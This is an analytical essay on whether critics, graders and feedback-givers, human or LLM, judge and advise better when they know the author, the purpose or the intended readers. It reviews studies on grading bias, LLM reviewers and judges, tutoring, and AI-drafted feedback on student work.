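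In grading, the effect of knowing about the author seems smaller but appears across many experiments. Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 20 studies with 1,935 graders, all of whom learned something about a student besides the work in front of them. The average effect was 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 36th percentile. The information included the student's race, physical unattractiveness and poor earlier work. No kind had a significantly larger effect than the others, though 23 comparisons are probably too few to rule out a difference. Looks are irrelevant to an essay's quality, but a teacher might think that knowing a student's earlier work leads to a better-informed mark.

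Acquaintance can also make markers generous. *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* (McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues, 2004) examined the marks of 399 medical students. Supervisors marked their own students about half a grade higher than second markers did, despite using a detailed marking sheet. Some of that difference could reflect things the supervisors had seen that the written report didn't show. The direction of bias can also be hard to predict. *A quasi-experimental study of ethnic and gender bias in university grading* describes conflicting findings on ethnicity and gender, and notes that a teacher who expects little of a student may reward them for exceeding those expectations.

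### Whether LLM reviewers do the same

Language models can favour prestigious authors. They have no careers to advance by pleasing a Nobel laureate, but they learned from text written by people who do. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and changed only the author's details. All nine favoured highly ranked universities, though most comparisons were ties. GPT-4o mini, for example, rated an accepted paper higher under the stronger university in 15% of comparisons and under the weaker one in 6%. One model wrote in its review, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." The author's record had a larger effect. In over 40% of comparisons, three of the models rated accepted papers higher when the author had 100 publications at top venues instead of none.

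Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. This measure produced almost no ties, and one small model, Ministral 8B, favoured the stronger university for accepted papers in 69% of comparisons. They call this hidden bias. But a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a win, so the 69% shows how consistent the preference is, not how large.

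*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an author's university affects an AI's judgement of a paper. GPT-4o mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, presented with invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. Across 402,500 responses, a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, though that result is statistically fragile. These effects are much smaller than the effect of Smith's name. But *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so few were close to rejection, and a university is a weaker cue than a Nobel prize.

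Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found that authors' affiliations had no effect on review scores. Two other models reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and one gave average scores of 7.43 with no author shown, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an obscure one. This is only weakly reassuring, because the models hardly distinguished between papers. A reviewer that gives nearly everything a seven will treat famous and obscure authors alike. Reading the text alone, the models gave averages between 7.0 and 7.2 to every group of papers, including clear rejections that human reviewers had scored at 3.4. They also caught only 12% of the errors that Alharbi had planted.

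All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. For now it seems sensible to withhold the name, which has little downside. Howell and colleagues argue that blinding is easier to enforce with a model than with a person, because the model receives only the text it is given. But GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of their ten papers after the names had been removed, apparently because earlier versions were in its training data, and the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts.

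A model may also be able to guess who wrote an anonymous paper. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model the title and abstract of a new paper and five possible authors from the same field. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, while twenty human researchers managed 11%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the human figure is oddly low and chance is the better comparison. When the other candidates came from a database that matched them more closely to the author's research, the model's shortlists averaged 2.78 names and included the author 51% of the time. Random shortlists of that length would do at least as well. Anonymity is therefore imperfect, but it probably still protects an author whose close colleagues work on the same problems.

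### Advice from a stranger

Even if the blinding works and the verdict on the drug-trial essay is fair, the statistician may still want to know what to do next. A critic who knows nothing about the statistician is at a disadvantage here, and may recommend cutting the algebra without knowing that the statistician cut it from the last draft and the editor asked for it back. Winstone and Boud's anonymous markers had the same trouble. A stranger can list an essay's faults but will find it hard to say which one this author should work on first.

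A defender of blind reading can reply that the essay's readers will be strangers too. Suppose the statistician writes that the drug had a "significant" effect, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result like it. A colleague who knows how the statistician talks will understand this, but a newspaper reader will probably think the effect was large. If a critic who has never met the statistician makes the same mistake and says so, the statistician learns that the word can mislead, which the colleague could easily have missed.

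The critic can help without knowing what the statistician meant, because the statistician can compare that meaning with what the critic understood. Something like this happened at the summer camp. The goal-free team guessed the course's goals from watching it, and one trainer found their report very helpful for reorganizing the actual goals. Eleven of the 12 evaluations that Youker compared were meant to improve a programme, so evaluators evidently think that not knowing the goals is useful for more than reaching verdicts.

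A stranger's reading helps most when the author can work out how to fix what was misread. An experienced writer who hears that "significant" misled someone will replace the word and say how large the effect was, but a beginner may learn only that the sentence failed. It also matters who the stranger is. Another statistician who had never heard of the author would read "significant" correctly and notice nothing wrong. A critic who wants to find out how the essay affects newspaper readers can know nothing about the statistician who wrote it, but has to know a good deal about those readers.

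## The view that purpose and readers matter but the person does not

Some people think a critic needs to know what a piece of work is for and who will read it, but needn't know anything about the person who made it. An editor can supply most of that knowledge about an essay in a sentence: "This is for a newspaper, and its readers have heard of the drug but won't follow any algebra." This would be equally true if someone else had written the essay.

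People who hold this view can agree with Carroll that critics should judge a superhero comic as a superhero comic, and with Wimsatt and Beardsley that the plan in the author's mind is not the standard. Reviewers of anonymous papers work roughly this way, since they know which journal they are reviewing for. Some LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare pieces of work, do too. *HoWToBench* (2026), a test of how well models write, has separate criteria for each type of text. The criteria for a speech include whether it has a clear goal, such as informing or persuading its audience. *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (2025) gives its judges different principles for each intended group of readers.

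### Seeing a work as one kind of thing or another

In "Categories of Art" (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that a work's aesthetic qualities depend partly on the category in which people perceive it. He imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas" (reprinted in Futility Closet, *Modes of Expression*, 2020). Every guernica has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface sticks out from the wall like a relief map, and may be rolling or jagged. This society would count Picasso's picture as a perfectly flat guernica. Walton thought they might find it cold or even dull, while we find it violent and disturbing, because every guernica has the same figures and only the flatness sets this one apart.

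Walton called a feature standard for a category if it helps to make a work a member, as flatness does for paintings. A feature is variable if it makes no difference to membership, and contra-standard if it tends to disqualify the work. People mostly take standard features for granted. Algebra is standard in a statistics journal, so specialists reading the drug-trial essay there will take the presence of a derivation for granted and examine its steps. Several pages of algebra are close to contra-standard in a newspaper, so readers there will mostly notice that the essay contains algebra.

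Walton thought some categories are correct for a given work and others aren't, so on his view the derivation can be good or bad even though the verdict changes with the category. Four considerations count towards a category being correct: the work has many of its standard features, the work seems better when perceived in it, the artist meant people to perceive the work in it, and the artist's society recognized it. Because the artist's intention counts, a critic can't ignore the artist completely. But the critic only has to learn what kind of thing the artist was making, and the other considerations often settle that anyway.

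*Are there correct categories for perception of art?*, a 2014 blog post, accepts that a cubist painting can look confused to someone who takes it for realism, but calls it a fallacy to think that finding the correct category makes aesthetic judgement objective. This worry is more serious for paintings than for commissioned work, because an editor who asked for a newspaper essay has settled which category matters, at least for deciding whether to print it.

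In *Aesthetic Properties*, a 2020 reply to commentators, Walton explains that critics often get the category right without research. Someone who has heard enough music of a certain kind automatically hears the next piece that way, and needs to look into its history only if there is reason for doubt. Walton also considers whether it matters that a listener hears music as composed by Brahms, and not just as Brahmsian in style, and finds little that the extra fact explains. If that is right, even a category with a person's name on it is mostly about the music. Walton allows that a work's origins can matter, as with a forgery, because they can change which category is correct. He is mostly willing to extend these points to literature, where a reader can experience a text as a detective story for as long as it goes on seeming like one.

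Some works have no clear category. *Beyond comparison*, an essay on Carroll's book, gives the example of the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, which viewers can judge without deciding its genre. The essay also argues that the best works in a category set its standards, so a critic can't help comparing new street photographs with Garry Winogrand's. If so, the phrase "a newspaper essay" in the editor's sentence tells critics what to look for only if they have read some good newspaper essays.

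### The reader in the workshop

The novelist Matthew Salesses thinks that teachers of creative writing forget that different societies have different categories. In a typical American workshop, students discuss a classmate's story while the classmate sits in silence. In *Craft in the Real World* (2021), Salesses argues that workshops assume the same reader for every story, which rewards one way of telling them. In *The Most Direct Good* (2019), an interview with Salesses, Joffre describes this reader as a straight white man. In Gulf Coast's *Rethinking the Creative Writing Workshop*, Salesses blames the way workshops talk about "the reader" for a problem he thinks is more common for marginalized writers.

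*25 Essential Notes on Craft from Matthew Salesses* defines craft as a set of expectations that belong to an audience. Western readers usually expect a plot in which someone wants something and an obstacle gets in the way. Salesses contrasts this with a four-part structure from East Asia, whose third part is a surprise instead of a confrontation. In his example, a man hands out flyers about a missing dog, and then a woman appears and asks whether anyone has found her dog. There is no confrontation, but readers now see that the story isn't about what they thought.

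Critics who don't know about such expectations can mistake successful work for failure. Western critics generally called traditional Chinese fiction formless, while the Chinese critic Zheng Zhenduo called it water-tight. Translators have cut digressions that the Chinese tradition treats as a sign of mastery. So when someone complains that a passage is unclear, Salesses asks, "Clear to whom?" The question is useful for judging the statistician's derivation but not for checking the arithmetic.

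*"‘Pure Craft’ Is a Lie" and other essays by Matthew Salesses* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, recommends Salesses's essays about fiction to writers and teachers outside fiction as well. The blogger counts statistical analysis as creative work and thinks the advice is useful even to people who don't share Salesses's politics.

In *Making Craft Conscious*, Ngo finds the link between power and craft almost self-evident but complains that Salesses neglects class. Describing readers only by their culture has the same problem, since a factory worker and a professor from the same country may expect different things of a novel. Describing readers can also lead to stereotyping. In *An Interview with Matthew Salesses*, Bucak worried that even well-meaning students would stereotype groups of people when they tried to imagine an audience. Salesses replied that he hadn't found this to be an issue.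 His students think about three rings of readers: the first people to see the draft, then perhaps a thousand ideal readers who would understand nearly everything, and finally the wider public that could make the book a bestseller.

An audience can be as small as one person. Salesses told Hazlitt that he always writes for one friend, the writer Kirsten Chen, who grew up in Singapore and needs some American things explained. A critic of his drafts would do well to know about Chen, as his reader, rather than about Salesses himself.

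A story can also have two audiences. Salesses describes one by Charles W. Chesnutt in which a woman who looks white wants to know who her mother was. A Black caretaker lets her believe that her mother was white, but Black readers would realize that the caretaker is the mother. A critic who knew about only one of these audiences could explain every sentence and still miss what the story meant to the other.

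Salesses gave up the rule that authors stay silent during discussion, because students were spending five or ten minutes on questions the author could have cleared up at once. He began asking authors what they were trying to do, and says this worked much better. From their answers, the class can learn what a story is for without learning much else about its author.

### Telling judges what a question was for

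Salesses's evidence comes from classrooms and literary history and doesn't include a test of whether students judge better once they know the audience. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested something similar on chatbots' answers. People who rank chatbots often show judges a question and two answers and ask which is better. But a good answer to a question like "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who is asking, and the judge doesn't know who that is.

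Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 questions from five standard collections and kept the 1,881 that three language models all rated too vague to answer well. For each question, the models wrote follow-up questions and possible answers, such as whether the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. Three pairs of models then answered the original questions, sometimes with this context and sometimes without it. Three people judged each pair of answers, for 2,700 ratings in total, and five LLM judges compared the same pairs.

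Context raised agreement, measured as the share of judges who sided with the majority, by 3 to 11 percentage points among the LLM judges. Among people it rose by 3 to 9 points, but only the largest of the six increases was statistically significant. People who had no context agreed between 66% and 71% of the time. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, though the comparison is rough because judges could also call a tie. People therefore hardly agreed at all without context, and still not much with it. Judges who had the context also had to check each answer against every item in it before choosing, so some of the gain may come from having a checklist.

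Context could also reverse a ranking, as it did for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Who had the context | Human judges: GPT-4o wins / Gemini wins | LLM judges: GPT-4o wins / Gemini wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Only the judges | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| The judges and the models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

When the models had the context, they wrote new answers, so a reversal there may show only that GPT-4o was better at using it. Giving the context only to the judges is a cleaner test, because they then judged the same answers as before. In that test, the LLM judges' verdicts changed and the human judges' verdicts hardly did. The other two pairs of models followed the same pattern. The LLM judges' ranking reversed for both pairs, although one pair had been almost level to begin with, and the human ranking reversed for neither. The evidence that knowing the purpose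 changes the verdict on the same work is therefore good for these LLM judges and weak for people, who judged only 100 questions for each pair.

Judges did give different reasons when they had context. The share of explanations based on things like style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and more mentioned relevance or correctness.

Malaviya and colleagues also looked for a default reader, in Salesses's sense, in chatbots' answers. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers would suit different kinds of users. The answers seemed to suit Western users best, as well as young or middle-aged users and those with middle or high incomes. When people rated some of the same answers, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is shaky.

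All of this concerns answers by 2024 models, not human work. Some of the context described the purpose of the answer, such as its length or intended audience, and some described the person asking, such as their age or profession. The person asking also reads the answer, so details about them are facts about the reader, like the blood pressure of someone who asks whether coffee is good for them. None of the context described the author, which was a language model.

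### Agreeing about the parts

A purpose might help judges agree, partly because they often see the same things in a piece of work but differ about what matters. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 single attributes such as clarity and detail. Two judges agreed 88.2% of the time about which answer had more of an attribute, but only 74.0% of the time about which answer was better. The gap was wider for seven human raters, who agreed 92.3% of the time about attributes and 62.1% of the time about which answer was better. However, they rated only 23 pairs, and the LLM judges had disagreed on 21 of them, so the 62.1% is probably lower than it would be on ordinary pairs.

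In one case, 19 of the LLM judges split 11 to 8 over which of two answers about working out at home was better. All 19 found the same answer more specific, and the 18 who gave a consistent opinion about insight all found the other more insightful. To settle the split, the judges need to know whether the person wants to understand exercise or to start doing some tonight, which they can't learn by rereading the answers.

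Cao and colleagues also estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. One of Google's Gemma models gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more to empathy than to correctness. Each collection of answers came with labels showing which answer was better, and longer answers tended to win in one collection and lose in another. When Cao and colleagues replaced the judges' own weights with weights fitted to each collection, average agreement with its labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, although the judges' assessments of the attributes stayed the same. An editor's brief ought to have a similar effect, but these weights came from labelled examples, and the experiment didn't test whether telling a judge the purpose would work as well.

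Knowing the purpose also can't settle every disagreement. Knowing that the drug-trial essay is for a newspaper, for example, won't resolve a disagreement about whether its arithmetic is right. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and about whether the final answer was correct 66.0% of the time.

Criticism that ignores the brief can do harm when someone acts on it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what an LLM judge could see on seven benchmarks. This mattered more than which of three judges they used, though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the constraints on them, the answers ended up worse than the originals, both in following instructions and in answering questions. In following instructions,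 the loss grew with every round of feedback, and it persisted when the judge could see the user's request but not the constraints. Similarly, a colleague who doesn't know a newspaper's word limit may keep suggesting helpful new paragraphs that make an essay too long to print.

However, Kumar and colleagues found that the judge got almost all of the benefit from about a tenth of the source material, so a brief as short as one sentence might be enough.

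### How much the readers are worth knowing

Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate what a piece of information is worth to someone who has to make a choice. Let *a* be a comment that the critic could make and *t* the purpose of the piece, including its readers. *U(a,t)* is how much the comment improves a piece with that purpose. The value of knowing the purpose is then

E[max U(a,t)] − max E[U(a,t)]

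where *E* is the average over the purposes that the piece might have, weighted by how likely they are, and *max* picks the best comment. On the left, the critic learns the purpose and then chooses the best comment for it. On the right, the critic has to choose one comment without knowing the purpose.

Suppose a colleague can make only one comment on the drug-trial essay, and thinks the essay is equally likely to be for newspaper readers or for specialists. The numbers here are invented, and a negative number means the comment makes the essay worse.

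| Comment | Newspaper readers | Specialists | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the derivation | +6 | −4 | 1 |
| State its assumptions | −3 | +5 | 1 |
| Fix the arithmetic | +3 | +3 | 3 |

A colleague who doesn't know the readers should mention the arithmetic, which is worth 3 for either audience. A colleague who knows them will recommend cutting the derivation for the newspaper, which is worth 6, or stating its assumptions for the specialists, which is worth 5. These average 5.5, so knowing the readers is worth 2.5, and the colleague should ask about them if the drawbacks of asking amount to less than that.

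Correcting the arithmetic is the best comment a critic can make without knowing which readership the piece is for, though for either readership some other comment would be better. A critic who knows nothing about a piece may therefore be sensible to comment only on its typos.

A critic often can't ask who the readers are and has to guess. Suppose the colleague guesses the readership from the essay's style and is right with probability *q*, whichever readership it is. After a guess of "newspaper", cutting the derivation is worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 4. After a guess of "specialists", stating the assumptions is worth 5*q* − 3(1 − *q*), or 8*q* − 3. The two guesses are equally common, so a colleague who always follows them averages 9*q* − 3.5. Ignoring the guess and sticking to the arithmetic is worth 3, so following the guesses is better only if *q* is above about 72%. A colleague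 who is right 60% of the time averages 1.9.

That colleague's mistake is to follow the guess every time. A critic who weighs its reliability correctly does no worse on average with a guess than without one, because they can always ignore it. They will cut the derivation after a guess of "newspaper" only if 10*q* − 4 is more than 3, that is, if *q* is above 70%. For "specialists" the threshold is 75%. If their guesses are right 72% of the time, they will follow "newspaper", ignore "specialists" and average 3.1, slightly better than never guessing.

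Real critics may not know how reliable their guesses are. A critic who is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 90% of the time will follow every guess and lose 1.1 on each comment. The calculation also assumes that a guess affects only which comment the critic chooses. If the guess also makes the critic kinder or harsher than the essay deserves, the critic could be better off without it.

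The same formula works for facts about the author, and it makes precise the view that the person doesn't matter. Once the critic knows the purpose, a further fact is useful only if it could change which comment is best. If cutting the derivation is the best advice for a newspaper essay whoever wrote it, it doesn't matter whether the author is a Nobel laureate or a first-year student. If the best advice does depend on the author, it also matters how often critics guess such facts correctly.

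### What the brief leaves out

The view seems right for verdicts, but it has exceptions for advice. Suppose the +6 for cutting the derivation is an average over two kinds of statistician. The first kind can explain the result in plain words without the algebra, and gains 10 from the comment. The second kind can't, so the cut leaves a gap in the essay and the comment is worth only 2. The colleague should tell that statistician to fix the arithmetic instead, which is worth 3. If both kinds are equally likely, knowing which one wrote the essay raises the average from 6 to 6.5. With other numbers, this knowledge could be worth much more or nothing, but the colleague can't get it from the editor's sentence about the readers.

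The editor may not know what the author has already tried, either. Salesses told Bucak that his students hand in "Writing Notes" with their drafts, explaining their decisions. If the statistician's notes mentioned a chart that two friends had misread, the colleague wouldn't waste the one comment on recommending a chart. This is a narrow fact about the author's history, and the colleague can use it without knowing anything about the statistician's traits or beliefs.

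A note about what an author should learn next is harder to write. Salesses told *Hazlitt* that students go home from workshops with advice, some great and some terrible, but that nobody has taught them how to revise the manuscript from there. In the worked example, *U* measures only how much a comment improves this essay. A teacher may care more about the statistician's next ten essays, and might use the one comment to explain how to compare two percentages instead of addressing the derivation. Whether that is a good use of the comment depends on whether the statistician already knows how to compare them, and a description of newspaper readers doesn't include that information.

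## Whether feedback fitted to the person helps more

A tutor could find out in a minute whether the statistician knows how to compare two percentages, then explain it or move on. Many people think this is why one-to-one tutoring works so well. If they are right, tutoring is strong evidence that good advice needs a model of the person, or at least of what the person understands.

Tutoring works. *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) reports that tutored students did between 0.4 and 2.3 standard deviations better than students in an ordinary class. *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos* (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017) cites a later review that found an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 79th percentile. People disagree about what produces the benefit.

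### Whether tutoring works because tutors adapt

The usual explanation is that tutors notice what each student doesn't understand and choose their explanations, hints and corrections to suit. Some experiments support part of this. When a computer tutor taught the programming language Lisp, students who got feedback on their errors did better on the final test than students who didn't, and immediate feedback halved the time they needed to reach the required standard. But a tutor can find an error in code without knowing much about who wrote it.

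Chi and colleagues suspected in 2001 that students learn from tutoring mainly through their own effort. Tutoring gives them far more chances to ask, answer and explain than a classroom does. By one count, a student asks about eight deep questions an hour with a tutor, but only about one question of any kind every nine hours in a classroom. If so, a tutor helps mainly by making the student think, and many different remarks will do that. This would explain why tutors with little training do about as well as those with more, and why tutors usually end up knowing the subject better.

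Tutors may not adapt much. Two professional physics tutors used as many as eight different tactics to teach the same rule, with no pattern that researchers could find. In another analysis, a tutor ignored the student's confusion five times out of six and continued with the lesson plan.

To test the rival explanation, Chi and colleagues recruited 11 nursing and biology students who had never tutored. Each taught one eighth-grader about blood circulation, using an 86-sentence text. They could teach however they liked, and they mostly explained. The average session contained 327 explanatory statements from the tutor and 14 questions from the student. A week later, the same tutors taught 11 other eighth-graders. This time the researchers told them to replace explanations and feedback with prompts like "What do you think?" Explanations fell to seven a session, and feedback statements fell from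 94 to 44.

The students learned about as much as before. They scored 65%, 46%, 33% and 41% on four kinds of question, from the easiest to questions about health that went beyond the text. The students who had heard all the explanations scored 64%, 45%, 35% and 31%. None of the differences was significant.

This is good evidence that students can do without most of a tutor's explanations, but weaker evidence that they can do without adaptation. About 73% of the tutors' prompts had some content, such as "What does blood do?", and the tutors based these on what the student had just said. The 2017 paper calls the prompts generic, which doesn't fit that count. With only 11 students in each group, the comparison could also easily miss a difference of 0.79 standard deviations, the average benefit of tutoring.

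The 2017 paper analyses a neater experiment, in which some students watched tutoring that was adapted to somebody else. Ten undergraduates were each filmed working through diffusion problems with a tutor. Other undergraduates watched the videos in pairs and filled in the same workbook together. On the 11 hardest questions of the final test, these pairs improved about as much as the tutored students. Pairs who watched the same tutors give a lecture did not improve significantly. An earlier experiment with physics problems also found that students could learn as much from watching tutoring as from receiving it.

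Nothing the tutor said in those videos responded to the people watching. It may still have suited them, because beginners tend to misunderstand diffusion in the same few ways. If so, a critic who knows beginners' usual mistakes might do nearly as well as one who knows the particular beginner. However, each observer also had a partner who could respond to what they said, so the experiment removed only the tutor's adaptation.

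These experiments cast some doubt on the usual explanation. They suggest that a tutor should respond to what the student has just said and get the student to say more. That requires attention during the session but little prior knowledge of the student.

### Responding to the work

Researchers can control exactly what the critic sees when feedback is written, which makes it easier to separate the work from the person. Johnson, Dittel and colleagues did this in *LLM Feedback Isn't Automatically Better*, using the e-textbook platform of their company, VitalSource. Students could practise by filling in a word missing from a sentence in their textbook. In April and May 2026, whenever a student's first answer was wrong, the platform randomly gave one of two kinds of feedback.

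For one kind of feedback, a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, was given the question, the right answer and the student's wrong answer, and wrote two or three sentences on why the student's answer didn't fit. The other kind was the same whatever the student had typed, most often another sentence from the book with the same word missing.

For example, a law textbook referred to "a personal injury by ______". The answer was "accident", but a student wrote "negligence". The model's feedback explained that negligence is a failure to take care, and included a prompt for the word that means an unexpected event that results in harm. The fixed feedback was a sentence about a worker who saw a psychiatrist for a year "following the ______".

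Across 33,834 such sessions, students assigned to the model's feedback got the next attempt right 16.5% of the time, against 16.9% for fixed feedback, a difference well within chance. Slightly fewer of them gave up and asked for the answer (61.0% against 64.3%), but their extra attempts were mostly wrong. Johnson and colleagues think a second sentence is a better cue for recalling an exact word than an explanation of the mistake. Their view is debatable for "accident", where the model's hint is practically a definition, but it is consistent with the overall figures.

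The model adapted its feedback to the work, not to the person. Anyone who typed "negligence" would have got much the same reply, however much law they knew. So the result isn't evidence against the value of knowing the student, since neither kind of feedback used that knowledge.

The study doesn't show that critics should ignore specific mistakes either. The platform blocked any reply that contained the answer, so 38% of the students assigned to the model's feedback got the fixed kind instead. This happened more often when their answers were nearly right. Recalling one word is also very different from revising an essay, where a fixed comment can't identify which paragraph is wrong.

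In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) built a system called FeedbackWriter to help teaching assistants comment on economics essays, and tested it at the University of Michigan. For each rubric item, GPT-4o looked for relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether they satisfied the item, and drafted a comment that the teaching assistant could use, edit or ignore. The trial covered 354 students, 11 teaching assistants and 1,366 essays. Lu and colleagues randomly assigned whole course sections to teaching assistants with or without the suggestions, and the sections switched conditions for the next assignment.

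Students' scores rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the final one with the suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimated the effect at half a standard deviation.

FeedbackWriter had no model of the student. Lu and colleagues call its comments personalized in the sense that they fit the essay. One student proposed a tax to correct a market failure without discussing how large it should be. An assistant using FeedbackWriter asked how to determine the efficient size of the tax. An assistant working without it told the student to "expand well on a thoughtful, well-reasoned solution", which could apply to almost any essay. The assistants taught their sections all semester and may have known some students well, but that was true with and without the software, so it can't explain the gain.

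Some of the gain may have come from the amount of feedback. Assistants with suggestions wrote 286 words per essay on average, and those without wrote 157. GPT-4o also scored the drafts with the same rubric it had used to suggest comments, although a human expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of its judgements. The trial therefore shows that students better met the rubric's criteria, which is useful if the rubric is good.

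The revisions improved, but this doesn't show that the students learned more economics. On a test the day after the final draft was due, the two groups did about equally well. The university's article, France's *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2026), quotes one of the researchers as saying that such a system "can help students learn more effectively", but the test results don't support that claim.

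Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also suggest that the content of feedback matters. Clearing House Unterricht's *Lernen in technologiegestützten Lernumgebungen* (2026) reports results from a 2023 meta-analysis of feedback in digital learning. Telling students only whether they were right had an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for giving them the right answer and 0.69 for explaining it. To write an explanation, a critic has to understand the subject, and perhaps the student's answer.

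Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback*, pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found no significant difference in performance between students who got feedback from AI and those who got it from people. The estimate (0.25, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.60) leaves room for a moderate difference. The result is at most weak evidence against a large advantage from teachers knowing their students, because people who write feedback for an experiment may not know the students either. Neither meta-analysis compares feedback that adapts to the individual with feedback that doesn't.

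### Fitting the delivery

Even if the advice is the same for everyone, its delivery might need to suit the person. Intuitively, an anxious student needs more encouragement than a confident one. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the evidence needed to check this.

They gave 321 Japanese high-school students seven multiple-choice biology questions as winter homework. GPT-5 had written six versions of the feedback for every answer a student could choose. The plain version said whether the answer was right and explained the point without giving the answer away. The others each added something:

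- brackets around the key terms
- a checklist of steps for revising
- more advanced material
- every step of the reasoning
- praise and encouragement

For each question, each student got one version of the feedback, chosen at random. After a wrong answer, 64% of second attempts were correct with the plain version, the highest rate, compared with 47% for the least successful version. Checklists, advanced material and praise all did significantly worse than the plain version. Praise may have done badly because it displaced concrete advice on what to change, which more than half of the encouraging comments lacked.

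The students rated the checklists highly on several criteria, though. A system that gave people the style they rated best could easily have given them one that helped less.

Furuhashi and colleagues also used a personality questionnaire to sort the students into three groups. The groups rated the feedback differently. Reserved students, for instance, found the encouraging comments relatively hard to understand. Furuhashi and colleagues warn against concluding that each personality has its own preferred style of feedback. They compared the groups only on ratings, not on correct answers, and no student got feedback chosen to suit their personality. The experiment measured how well students corrected an answer straight away, not what they remembered later.

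The best evidence that delivery matters comes from experiments on "wise feedback". *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) is about African American students who get criticism from white teachers. These students may reasonably wonder whether the criticism reflects the essay or the teacher's prejudice, and if it might be prejudice, they have less reason to revise. A teacher can remove some of the doubt by explaining why they gave the criticism. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who writes, "I have high standards and I know you can meet them."

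Yeager and colleagues tested messages like this on seventh-graders who received critical comments from their teacher on an essay. In one experiment the message made students more likely to hand in a revision, and in another it improved their final drafts. The effects were generally larger for African American students than for white students, and particularly large for African American students who mistrusted their school.

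Both parts of the message seem to matter. In earlier laboratory studies, feedback that mentioned only high standards, or only that the student could do better, didn't improve minority students' motivation. Putting some praise before the criticism didn't help African American students either.

The experiments were double-blind and the students who received the message were chosen at random, so the teachers weren't picking out students they had particular confidence in. This is true even though the message includes the words "I know you can meet them", which sound as if they depend on knowing the student. The researchers instead needed to know why some students distrust criticism, which is knowledge about a situation that many students share.

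A teacher doesn't need to find out which students mistrust the school if the message helps those students a lot and does the others no harm, because the teacher can write it to everyone. By the reasoning in the previous section, a fact is useful only if it could change what the critic does. The laboratory studies found that the message did not affect white students' responses.

The later evidence is thinner. Kalkstein and colleagues call the earlier field experiments small-scale. Their pilot trained 36 teachers to give wise feedback and looked at the teachers' understanding and confidence, so it doesn't show whether students revised more. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* describes its experiment with 94 undergraduates as the first conceptual replication in a new setting. Its conclusion that strong relationships are central to feedback is broader than the claim that one sentence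 gets people to revise.

### What the critic had to know

Putting the experiments side by side shows how little most of them asked of the critic.

| Study | What the feedback responded to | Knowledge of the individual it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues (2001), prompting | What the student had just said | None from before the session |
| Chi and colleagues (2017), videos | A different student | None about the observers |
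| Johnson and colleagues | One wrong answer | None |
| Lu and colleagues | The essay and the rubric | None for the AI suggestions |
| Furuhashi and colleagues | The wrong option chosen | None; personality was recorded but not used |
| Yeager and colleagues | The essay, and a common reason for mistrust | None for the added message |

The evidence is clearest for feedback that responds to the work, at least for essays. Some evidence also supports fitting how feedback is delivered, but the delivery that worked was fitted to the predicament people were in rather than to their personalities.

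The case for knowing someone's skill level is more indirect. Tutors can stay on a topic until the student has mastered it, while a class usually has to move on. Chi and colleagues report that without this difference, the benefit of tutoring in the most favourable studies falls from about two standard deviations to about one. Those studies are old and their estimates are well above the later average, so the exact size is doubtful. But it is plausible that students gain something from not moving on too early, and for that a tutor has to know whether the student has understood the topic, which a short test can show.

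Skill may also affect which kind of help works. The eighth-graders whose tutors only prompted them made up for the missing explanations partly by reading more, and what they learned from it depended on how well they could read. Weak readers might have needed the explanations.

None of these studies tested whether knowing the individual more fully, such as their history, goals or temperament, makes feedback more helpful. To test that, researchers would have to give the same critic the same draft and brief, with and without accurate facts about the writer, then compare what the writers did next.

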